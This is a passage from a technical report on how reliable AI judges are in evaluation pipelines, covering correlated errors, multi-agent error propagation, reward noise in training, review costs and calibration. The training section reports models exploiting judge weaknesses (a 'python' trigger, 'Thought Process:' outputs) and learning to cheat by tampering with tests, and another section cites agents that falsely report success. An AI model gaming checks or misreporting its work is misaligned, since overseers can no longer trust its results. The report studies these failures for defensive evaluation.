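The estimate that roughly 4 in 10 summaries would contain an undetected evaluation error is based on a 39% figure that counts every wrong verdict, including rejections of good summaries, which someone usually checks again. The number of bad summaries that pass depends on how many are bad to begin with. If 10% of summaries contain a medication error and the judge misses 15% of those, 1.5% of all summaries pass with one.

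The formula also assumes that the three judges check different things. If they all check the same thing, a bad summary passes only when all three miss the problem. If each judge independently misses 15% of bad summaries, the chance of that is 0.15³, or about 0.3%. An operator therefore needs to know whether an extra stage adds a new task with its own errors or another chance to catch earlier errors.

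### When stages fail on the same cases

Judges rarely err independently, because a case that misleads one often misleads another. Let r be the correlation between two judges' errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err on the same cases. If each has an error rate of p, then

P(both wrong) = p² + r × p(1 − p),

P(at least one wrong) = 2p − P(both wrong).

| Correlation | At least one of two judges wrong | Both wrong |
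|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 2.3% |
| 0.6 | 20.1% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 15.0% |

The table uses an error rate of 15%. As the correlation rises, the errors occur in fewer cases, so the chain formula overstates how many cases contain an error. But the second judge becomes less likely to catch the first judge's errors. At a correlation of 0.6, both judges miss the same problem more than four times as often as independent judges would.

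The healthcare review states that correlation increases the chance of an error somewhere in a chain, but its formula gives the opposite result. For the three discharge-summary judges, a correlation of 0.6 lowers that chance from 39% to 19%. The formula is only approximate, since at a correlation of 1 it gives 6%, whereas three judges that always err together would err in 15% of cases. The 0.6 is also a rough substitute for a correlation coefficient, because it comes from a finding that models agree 60% of the time when both are wrong.

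Measured correlations are somewhat lower but still substantial. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to label products for online shops, found an average correlation of 0.53 between the errors of judges from the same model family and 0.34 between those of judges from different families. Using another company's model for the second check therefore reduces the correlation but does not make the checks independent.

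*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found both effects of correlation in one test. All nine judges were right on 290 of 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong on fewer than one item.

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) tested a three-stage program that finds names in news text, links each name to a database entry and assigns it a type. Each stage had a threshold meant to pass 90% of cases. If the stages were independent, 72.9% of cases would pass all three, but 86.5% did. All the failures were in the 20% of cases where the first stage was least confident. Some stages may have passed more than 90%, which would explain part of the gap. The scores measure each model's confidence in its own output, so the result is better evidence that low confidence clusters on hard cases than that errors do.

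### False figures planted in financial reports

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 false figures in a chain of four AI agents to see what happens to a particular error. The first agent, a researcher, extracts figures from company filings. An analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into a report, and a reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text. Singh and Pawar inserted the false figures right after the first stage, changing dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

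Singh and Pawar illustrate the process with Boeing's cost of goods sold. The researcher reports $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase that did not happen, and the writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer has no filing to check the figure against and approves the analysis as sound.

In the first experiment, a GPT-4o judge, also without the filings, looked for suspicious claims in each agent's output. It flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher's output, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the reviewer's. Some of this decline may be harmless, because a judge can't flag a figure that is no longer there. In a later experiment with no checks, 39% of the planted figures had disappeared by the final report. But a wrong growth rate calculated from a figure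 can remain after the figure is gone.

At the first stage, Llama-3-70B caught 51.4% of the errors and the stronger Qwen3.5-397B caught 87.0%. Wrong percentages were usually easy to spot because they looked implausible. Wrong dollar amounts were harder to spot because a large company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher than they are. A current model would probably beat these scores, but no judge can recognise a plausible false figure without the source, however capable it is.

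The last experiment compared no checks, one check at the end, and a check after each hand-off. A simple program checked figures against reference answers.

| Arrangement | Planted errors in the final report | Reports free of planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| Check at the end | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| Check at each hand-off | 16.2% | 68.6% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, but their experiment does not isolate timing. The final check could flag an error but not change the report, so the difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is almost certainly due to chance. In the first experiment, a similar program found 67.1% of the planted errors in the last agent's output. A final check that could send a report back would therefore probably do far better than 58.4%.

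Early checks still have an advantage, though a smaller one than the paper's main figures suggest. The checks after the researcher, analyst and writer flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of all planted errors. Singh and Pawar take the 10.7% to mean that nearly 90% of errors had become impossible to catch. But only 24.6% of the planted errors were still in the text when the third check ran, partly because the earlier checks had worked. Of the errors still in the text when each check ran, the three checks caught about 78%, 74% and 43%.

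The experiment also shows that the independence assumption can fail badly. Singh and Pawar multiply the three miss rates, 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, and predict that 10.6% of errors will survive, but 23.1% escaped all three checks. Some of these later disappeared from the text without being caught, so only 16.2% reached the final report. The first check missed 85 errors, and the other two together caught only five of those. All three ran the same program, so a figure in a format that the first check mishandled probably got past the others too. Separate models can also miss the same errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 both missed 30 of the 346 errors at the first stage, when independent misses would give about 12. That is a correlation of about 0.34, the same as *SynthAVE* found between model families.

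These rates apply to planted errors in an older pipeline, whose agents ran on GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Singh and Pawar did not test errors smaller than 5%, which would be harder to catch. A live pipeline has no reference answers, though in this case it could compare figures with the filings. The lesson for operators is to check a figure against its source before another agent uses it.

A judge that can't see the source can even prefer the worse report. When a model scored the reports for internal consistency, those checked at each hand-off got 3.93 out of 5 and those checked only at the end got 4.44. Part of this difference is probably noise, because the unchecked reports got only 4.16 and the final check could not have improved them. But removing a false figure doesn't raise a report's consistency score, and can lower it by leaving a gap in the report.

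### Noticing an error without fixing it

The checks at each hand-off flagged 266 errors and gave the next agent the value to use. In 87 of these cases, the false figure disappeared but the correct one did not replace it, so a flag in the logs does not show that the error was corrected.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied what happens when models reconsider their answers to mathematics and science questions. In some experiments, three copies of a model debated a question for five rounds, and in others a model reviewed its own answer. They counted any changed answer as a detection, even if the model changed it for no good reason. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, the new answer was wrong in 53% to 94% of these changes.

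Changing one wrong answer to another does not lower accuracy, so the share of changes that end in a wrong answer is a poor guide to whether a review stage is worth having. On competition mathematics, 84% of GPT-4.1's changes during debate ended in a wrong answer, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, fell from 42% to 33% on school mathematics. In the other six debate tests, the change in accuracy ranged from −1.2 to +5.4 points.

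Nilayam and colleagues report that under 2% of all changes were harmful, meaning they turned a right answer into a wrong one. That is hard to reconcile with their other figures. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to graduate-level science questions, about a third of its 126 changes ended in a right answer, but its accuracy fell by 2 points. It must have changed many right answers to wrong ones to outweigh those gains. An operator who adds a review stage should have people label a sample of answers from before and after it, and count the changes in each direction.

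### When later stages reduce errors

Passing text from one agent to the next does not always make it less reliable. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had agents revise each other's answers on ten general topics, such as DNA and the Roman Empire. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported claims, with lower scores being better. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

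The agents reduced the number of unsupported claims partly by removing material. When Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next, the next agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% unchanged, worsened 7.3% and deleted 11.4%. In another 3.8% of cases, it spoiled or needlessly removed a true claim. Factual accuracy fell slightly over the chain, from 0.789 to 0.769.

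Differences between the models explain some of the improvement. Each model's average matches the average for one position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main test and Llama-3-70B always went third. In a separate test of different orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had final scores of 0.326 and 0.338. These are worse than the 0.272 with Llama at the end but better than the roughly 0.42 that GPT-5.3 scored when it went first, so revision itself also seems to have helped.

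Unlike those in the financial pipeline, the later agents here could see the original question and every earlier answer, and their training covered the topics. A model can correct a mistake about photosynthesis using what it learned in training, but it needs the filing to check a company's costs. A wrongly approved refund is more like the financial case, since a later program can't check what the customer bought without looking up the order.

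### Errors that return through training

An accepted error can also change the model that produces the next answers. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a checker (which may be an AI judge) gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. If the checker wrongly approves an answer, the model learns to write more answers like it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of wrong rewards and found that the kind of error matters more than how common it is.

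Random errors are the mildest. Suppose a checker rewards a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones. Right answers then earn an average reward of 1 − b and wrong answers earn a, so the difference is

J = 1 − a − b.

When J is above zero, right answers get higher rewards on average than wrong ones, so the model should still learn, though more slowly. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. The judges described earlier, which recognised 96% of valid feedback and caught 25% of invalid feedback, would have a J of about 0.21 if their errors were random.

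Some models tolerate much of this noise. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, training raised Qwen2.5-7B from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. The Qwen result may overstate the model's tolerance for noise, because random rewards raised a related Qwen model by 21.4 points on the same test. That model could complete more than half of the test's problems when given the first 60% of each, so the problems were probably in its training data.

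Wrong approvals seem to do more damage than wrong rejections. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) added random errors to the rewards used to train a model to write code. The model scored 20.8 with correct rewards. When J (the rate of approving good code minus the rate of approving bad code) was 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most of the errors were rejections of good code and 14.6 if most were approvals of bad code.

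Errors that follow a pattern can also be fairly harmless if the model has no way to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied software tests that approve some wrong programs. The tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems. Another study used a model's own wrong answers as training labels. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong.

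The worst results come from errors that a model can learn to trigger. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues trained a model with a checker that wrongly approved answers containing the word "python". The model's final accuracy on arithmetic tasks was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Real AI judges have similar weaknesses. One tended to approve replies that opened as if they were about to reason, and after a model was trained against it, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

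An audit before training can easily miss such a weakness, because the model may rarely produce the trigger until training rewards it. A confidence threshold won't help either if the judge approves the trigger with high confidence. The judge's task also gets harder as the model improves. One checker without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. An operator who trains on a judge's verdicts should therefore keep auditing accepted answers from the current version of the model.

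A few bad examples can matter in ordinary training data too. Researchers trained six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the tests. In later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Of eight models trained without these examples, two also learned to cheat, but their performance only stalled. These samples are too small to give a reliable rate, but the results are a reason to check what kinds of errors a filter lets through as well as how many.

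Li and colleagues worry about a slower version of this in medicine. A judge that shares the model's knowledge gaps would reward the resulting mistakes, and each round of training would reinforce them. None of the studies in their review tested this. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which a model's own most common answer was treated as correct. In one, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps. The reward itself kept rising, so someone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

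## Working out how much labour the judge still saves

A pipeline with an automated judge has four costs: judge calls, reviews of escalated cases, audit labels, and the later cost of accepted errors. The first three appear in bills and timesheets. The fourth often falls on another team months later, so an operator can easily leave it out.

In the example with 10,000 verdicts, the operator accepts 7,000 and expects 350 errors, but gets 1,400. Suppose a review costs $2 and an accepted error costs $20, which would make 0.9 the right threshold for a calibrated judge. The judge calls cost $12 per 1,000, as with GPT-6 Astra, and people audit 300 accepted verdicts.

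| Cost | What the operator expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Judge calls | $120 | $120 |
| Reviews of 3,000 escalated cases | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Audit labels | $600 | $600 |
| Accepted errors | $7,000 | $28,000 |
| Total | $13,720 | $34,720 |

Reviewing all 10,000 cases by hand would cost $20,000. The operator therefore expects the judge to save $6,280, but using it costs $14,720 more than manual review. The table ignores the roughly 60 errors that the audit would correct. The judge calls make up less than 1% of either total, so switching to a cheaper judge would save little. The operator learns about the $21,000 in unexpected costs from the $600 audit.

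These results depend heavily on the prices. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* includes a similar cost analysis of human audits and warns that its break-even points are only a guide, because human and computing costs vary. An operator who can't put a price on an error can count reviews instead.

### How many extra reviews it takes

The judge in the example appears to save 70% of the human labels, because people review only 3,000 of the 10,000 cases. But the operator expected no more than 350 accepted errors, and meeting that target means finding and correcting 1,050 of the 1,400 accepted errors.

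If the judge's confidence can't tell right from wrong among the accepted cases, reviewers can only pick cases at random. One in five contains an error, so they need to check 1,050 / 0.20 = 5,250 more cases. People then review 8,250 cases in total, and the saving falls from 70% to 17.5%. In general, when the true error rate is above the promised one,

saving = share of cases accepted × (promised error rate / true error rate).

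Here the saving is 0.70 × (0.05 / 0.20) = 17.5%. If the true error rate were 10%, it would be 35%. The 300 audit labels count towards the extra reviews, since they are also random checks of accepted cases.

Better discrimination reduces the number of extra reviews, because reviewers can start with the least confident accepted verdicts. The table compares four judges with the same 1,400 accepted errors. AUROC here covers only the accepted cases.

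| Where the errors are | AUROC | Extra reviews | Total reviews | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.50 | 5,250 | 8,250 | 17.5% |
| Three quarters in the least confident half | 0.66 | 3,500 | 6,500 | 35% |
| Three quarters in the least confident 30% | 0.78 | 2,100 | 5,100 | 49% |
| All at the very bottom | 1.00 | 1,050 | 4,050 | 59.5% |

Even perfect ranking doesn't restore the 70%, because people still have to correct 1,050 errors that the operator hadn't planned for.

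The AUROC for all 10,000 cases can be misleading. The judge in the example is wrong on 40% of the escalated cases and 20% of the accepted ones. That difference alone gives an overall AUROC of about 0.61, even if confidence is useless within each group. An operator who wants to know how many reviews are needed to fix the accepted cases should calculate the AUROC from the audit sample.

The JEV results described earlier show how much ranking can help. Reviewing only the 151 verdicts with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95 would remove 46% of the accepted errors. Reviewers choosing at random from all 720 accepted verdicts would need to check about 330 to remove as many.

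A second program can also rank the accepted cases, which could help reviewers decide what to read first. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests a small classifier that looks for AI agents that report success on tasks they failed. When it flagged 10% of the agents' runs, half the flags were false alarms, so it isn't accurate enough to act without review. The classifier takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge. Its scores correlated only moderately with the judge's, at 0.41, and each caught failures that the other missed.

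### When false alarms take up the reviewers' time

Some accepted errors create work immediately, because the verdict is an alarm that someone has to investigate. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. The company's judges check the tools' output for problems such as false claims, excessive praise or a failure to respond to a student in distress. Each judge looks for one kind of failure and returns a pass or a fail with a reason. Analysts use the failures to decide what to change in the product. A separate system handles urgent safety alerts.

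Over six months, the judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second model re-examined all of them and confirmed only 6%. The second model can also be wrong, but flags that it so rarely confirms are a poor use of an analyst's time. In one incident, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to investigate to find that the cause was a vendor's upgrade to the judge's model.

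When real failures are rare, most of the flags from even a fairly accurate judge are false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are bad, and a judge catches all 10 but also flags 1% of the good answers. Analysts then receive about 110 flags, of which about 100 are false.

MagicSchool made three changes to 21 of its judges. It chose the best model for each judge. It rewrote many of the rubrics so that a judge would report only clear failures, or failures that dominated the answer. For most of the judges, it ran the same model up to five times and sent an answer to analysts only if every run failed it. Requiring every run to agree amounts to measuring confidence by repetition and setting the threshold at 1.0. Since the process stops as soon as one run passes the answer, and most answers pass, the average stays close to one call per answer.

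Rohlfs and colleagues measured the effect on 2,482 synthetic test cases:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags that are real) | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Flags read per real failure | 167 | 2 |

If an analyst needs five minutes per flag, reading them all would take about 334 hours before the changes and 7 hours after.

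The true improvement is probably smaller. The team chose its settings using the same test cases, so results on new cases would likely be worse. People also read all 88 of the later flags, whereas fixed rules dismissed some of the earlier 4,002. Confirmed failures nearly doubled while the number of flags fell by 98%, which suggests that the rules may have dismissed some real failures. But even if the earlier flags included 200 real failures, their precision would have been only 5%.

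Rohlfs and colleagues did not test each change separately. In an early round, using three runs instead of one reduced the flags from three of the most important judges by about 40%, and the team's records suggest that the new rubrics accounted for most of the remaining reduction. One judge, which looks for shallow answers, went from flagging 55% of the test cases to 0.1%. Five other judges, which check whether a tool followed its instructions, still flagged between 2% and 21% of cases, and the team did not put the new versions into use.

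Fewer flags can also mean more missed failures. To check for this, the team wrote 570 severe failures, and the revised judges caught all of them. This is only weak evidence about milder failures, which are easier to miss when every run must agree. If each run catches a certain kind of failure 80% of the time, and the runs are independent, all five runs will catch it only 33% of the time. Repeated runs of one model tend to agree, so the real loss is probably smaller, but nobody measured it. The company keeps cases where the runs disagreed in a separate, lower-priority record. Rohlfs and colleagues say the unanimity rule would be wrong for a system that has to block harmful content.

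### Correcting an average score

An operator who only wants to know how often a chatbot is right can correct the judge's average without using its confidence. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that medical researchers have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Let θ be the chatbot's true accuracy, q₁ the share of right answers that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it fails. The judge passes some right answers and some wrong ones, so its pass rate is

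p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

Solving for θ, as in the earlier correction for auditors' mistakes, gives the corrected score:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose the judge passes 90% of right answers and fails 70% of wrong ones. A chatbot with true accuracy θ then gets a score of p = 0.6θ + 0.3, so a chatbot with a true accuracy of 0.90 scores 0.84. The correction recovers the true accuracy, since (0.84 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 0.90. The judge's score is too low for chatbots with a true accuracy above 0.75 and too high for those below it.

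The judge also makes systems look more alike than they are. A chatbot with an accuracy of 0.80 scores 0.78, and a true difference of 10 points between two chatbots appears as 6. The factor of 0.6 is q₀ + q₁ − 1, the same quantity as J in the discussion of training rewards.

The correction can also fix a wrong ranking if the operator measures the judge's rates separately for each system. In the earlier release example, B, the worse version, had a pass rate of 81%, and A had 78%. Applying the formula to each version with the judge's rates for that version gives their true accuracies, 75% for B and 80% for A. Using one pair of rates for both would leave B ahead.

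Correcting a score makes it less precise, because dividing by 0.6 enlarges its random error. Even if the operator knows the judge's rates exactly, the corrected score requires 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many judged cases to be as precise as the uncorrected one. When the true accuracy is 0.90, matching the precision of a human-labelled sample takes about 4.1 judged cases per human label.

Judged cases take little labour to produce, so this need not be a problem. Measuring the judge's rates takes more, because it requires human labels. Lee and colleagues ask whether those labels would be better used to measure the chatbot directly. If the judge is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers, their formula implies that the correction can beat human labels alone only when both rates are above about 85%. With both rates at 90%, it does so only if the chatbot's accuracy is between about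 17% and 83%.

None of the seven judges tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. The results depend on the task as much as on the judge, and newer judges may well do better.

### Combining human labels with judged cases

Prediction-powered inference uses the same two sets of data in a different way. The operator takes the judge's average score on a large set of cases, then subtracts the judge's average error on a smaller set that people have also labelled:

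estimate = judge's average on the large set − average of (judge − human) on the labelled set.

A tuned version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. It adjusts the average of the human labels by a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's averages on the two sets. If λ is zero, the estimate uses only the human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered estimates are more precise than the correction that Lee and colleagues use, as long as both sets come from the same mix of cases. Their formulas give the following margins of error for the judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.7, a true accuracy of 0.90, 200 random human labels and an unlimited number of judged cases:

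| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±4.2 points |
| Correction from the judge's two rates | ±7.4 points |
| Prediction-powered, plain | ±4.7 points |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | ±3.6 points |

With this judge, two of the three methods do worse than using human labels alone. The tuned version, with λ at about 0.4, does slightly better.

The correction from the two rates has a different advantage because it still works when the labelled cases come from a period when the chatbot's accuracy was different. Suppose people labelled answers from an old chatbot that was right 70% of the time. The judge would have scored it at 0.72, which is 2 points too high. The new chatbot is right 90% of the time, and the judge scores it at 0.84. The plain prediction-powered method subtracts the old error of 2 points and gives 0.82, while the correction from the two rates gives the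 correct 0.90. The correction works only if the judge's rates haven't changed, so it would fail if the new chatbot's wrong answers were more persuasive.

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) describes how Amazon used prediction-powered estimation to test changes to a shopping search service in India. Many customers there mix Hindi and English, and two new versions of the service rewrote their queries before searching. People labelled the top results for 100 queries, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged the top results for another 8,400. The percentages are the share of the top four results that were relevant, shifted to hide the real baseline.

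| Method | Existing search | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Judge only | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| Combined estimate | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |

Version 2 scored slightly higher using the judge alone, while version 1 scored higher in the combined estimate. In a live test, version 1 raised daily sales by 4.1% and version 2 by 1.7%, so the combined estimate was right. But the 100 human labels had already given the same ranking, so the live test doesn't show that the judge contributed anything.

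Much of the gap between the judge and the people comes from their different definitions of relevance. The human figures in the table count partial matches as irrelevant, but the judge's published prompt counts them as relevant. When partial matches count as relevant, the human figure for the existing search is 93.0%, so the judge's 82.0% is too low instead of too high. The method can correct for a mismatch like this because it works regardless of why the judge and the people disagree. An operator should still fix the prompt, since using the same definition will probably leave less to correct.

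In a separate test on public data, Divekar and Majumder used 30 labelled queries and 60,000 judged by a model. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, the standard error fell from 4.45 to 3.50 points, which made the 30 labels equivalent to about 48. The judging cost $946, or about $52 per label saved. With Claude 3 Haiku, the 30 labels were equivalent to about 40, and the judging cost $79, or about $8 per label saved.

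Most of that spending was probably unnecessary. If an operator has n labelled cases, judging 10n more gives ten elevenths of the reduction in variance that unlimited judging would. The paper's figures are inconsistent on this point. In a second table, Sonnet has a standard error of 3.45 with 300 judged queries and 4.45 with 60,000, which would mean the larger set gave no benefit.

### Getting more from very few labels

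When human labels are scarce, the judge's measured error rates can be far off by chance. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, address this with constrained maximum likelihood, a method first circulated in April 2026. It finds the combination of failure rate and judge error rates that best fits all the data, while keeping the judge's error rates within a plausible range. That range comes from the human labels and narrows as more are added.

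This reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, by up to about 9% compared with methods such as tuned prediction-powered inference, like having 10% more labels. The improvement reached about 30% when Shen and colleagues first grouped the cases by the judge's confidence and estimated each group separately. Confidence can therefore help with averages too, even if it isn't calibrated, as long as it separates cases where the judge is more reliable from those where it is less reliable.

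The disadvantage is bias, because the method normally uses a 75% range, which misses the judge's true rate about a quarter of the time. If an operator fixes the range in advance and gets it wrong, the bias remains however many cases the judge evaluates. When failures are rare, the most damaging mistake is a wrong range for how often the judge marks good answers as failures. The method therefore suits an operator with a few dozen labels better than one with a thousand.

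*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) suggests collecting more human labels for the kinds of cases where the judge predicts them poorly, as another way to stretch a small budget.

### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that there is a limit to what any of these corrections can achieve without introducing bias. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and the true ones. With n human labels and any number of judged cases, the best possible unbiased estimate is only as precise as one from

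n / (1 − ρ²)

human labels. The judge's verdicts account for a share ρ² of the variation in the true ones, and only human labels can settle the rest. The share of labels saved is therefore at most ρ². For the judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.7 and a chatbot with an accuracy of 0.90, ρ² is 0.24, so 200 labels are worth at most about 264.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4. At that threshold, the labels are as useful as about 1.5 times as many would be without the judge.

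Dorner and colleagues also prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The judge can then at most double the value of the human labels. These conditions often hold for the newest models, since a company testing its best model may have no better one to judge it.

This is because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it is checking. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge's verdicts are also right 900 times. At best, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also fails 100 right ones, so half of the answers it fails are right. This gives a ρ² of 0.44, and each human label counts for as much as 1.8 labels would without the judge. A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any saving, because a judge that passed every answer would also reach 90% agreement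 and would save no labels.

In the experiments with yes-or-no scores, the limit on the gain exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, but the gain stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the model it evaluated.

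The limit of two doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, as when the judge can run a program to check the answer. It also doesn't apply when a company uses a small, cheap model in its product and a much stronger one as the judge, as companies often do. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model it judges, the limit rises from two to eight. The general formula still applies, so the operator can estimate ρ² from a labelled sample and work out the most labour the judge could save.

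All of these limits concern the measurement of an average. They don't restrict how many individual cases a pipeline can safely accept without review.

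## Repairing the confidence or the threshold

Suppose an audit finds that 20% of a judge's accepted verdicts are wrong, although its confidence implied that only 5% would be. The operator can rescale the confidence, move the threshold, or change how the pipeline reaches its verdicts. Rescaling and moving the threshold are easy, but they help only if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

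### Rescaling the confidence

Temperature scaling replaces each confidence c with

g(c) = σ(logit(c) / T),

where logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. The operator fits T on labelled cases. (It is not the setting that controls how much a model's replies vary.) A T above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5. With T = 2, the formula takes the square root of the odds, so a confidence of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 3 to 1, or 0.75.

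Platt scaling fits two numbers:

g(c) = σ(a × logit(c) + b).

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. It leaves a confidence of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't bring 0.90 below 0.5 even if the judge is usually wrong at that level. Platt scaling with a nonzero b can, because b moves all the confidence scores up or down. With a = 0.5 and b = −1.5, for example, 0.90 becomes 0.40.

The operator fits either formula by choosing the values that minimize log loss. Log loss is the average, over all verdicts, of −ln g(c) when the verdict is right and −ln(1 − g(c)) when it is wrong, so confident errors raise it most.

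The hypothetical judge with 200 labelled verdicts, whose ECE was 0.115, shows what temperature scaling can do. The table applies T = 2 to the average confidence in each bin.

| Reported confidence | Accuracy | Confidence after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The ECE falls to 0.022, and the Brier score falls from 0.205 to 0.191. With a threshold of 0.9, the pipeline used to accept the 80 verdicts in the last row, 16 of which were wrong. It now escalates all 200, so no verdicts are accepted automatically. This is the right result because no group of this judge's verdicts reaches 90% accuracy.

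### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Both formulas are strictly increasing as long as a is above zero, so they keep verdicts in the same order of confidence and preserve ties. AUROC depends only on that order, so it cannot change, as Afrin and Shihab prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. The judge in the table has an AUROC of 0.61 before and after.

Rescaling corrects the accuracy that a threshold implies, but a threshold of 0.75 on the new scores accepts exactly the verdicts that 0.90 accepted on the old ones. If a right and a wrong verdict both have a confidence of 0.95, both scores are rescaled to 0.81, and no formula that uses only the confidence can separate them.

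This matters when an operator chooses which confidence measure to repair. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared two measures for Qwen2.5-7B, a small judge, on three sets of answer pairs. The judge's stated confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.13 to 0.15, against 0.21 to 0.24 for its token probabilities. But the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.50, no better than chance, while the token probabilities reached 0.66 to 0.73. The token probabilities are the better choice, because rescaling can correct their calibration but cannot make the stated confidence rank correct judgments above wrong ones.

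### Setting the threshold directly on labelled cases

If rescaling doesn't change the ranking, an operator might reasonably skip it. The operator could instead try several thresholds on labelled cases, count the errors above each, and keep the lowest threshold with an acceptable error rate. This works only if future cases resemble the labelled ones, and it suits a pipeline that makes a single decision where the consequences of an error are fixed.

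Setting the threshold directly works less well when the costs of errors vary. If a human check costs $2, the right threshold is 0.90 for a $20 refund, 0.95 for a $40 refund and 0.99 for a $200 refund. An operator who sets thresholds directly needs enough labelled cases to find each one, whereas a calibrated score works with all three. Scores also need to be calibrated if someone adds them up to predict the number of errors or compares them with another judge's.

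A threshold chosen by its average error rate can also let through verdicts that cost more to accept than to review. In the JEV test described earlier, 7.9% of the verdicts above 0.90 were wrong, which would satisfy a limit of 10%, but 17% of those between 0.90 and 0.95 were wrong. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, people should review the verdicts in that band. An operator who sets the threshold by cost should therefore look at the error rate just above it.

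### When the labels come from another task

A new pipeline has few labelled cases of its own, so its operator may borrow a correction from another task. Afrin and Shihab tested this using 12 open models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges. The judges read answers to eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summarisation and code, and stated the probability that each answer was right. Each of the 1,176 transfers applied a correction fitted on one task to the same judge's scores on another.

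The main set of 448 transfers used eight of the smaller judges. The table gives the average Brier score on the new task and the share of transfers in which the correction made that score worse.

| Correction | Source of labels | Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.414 | – |
| Platt | One other task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature | One other task | 0.267 | 13% |
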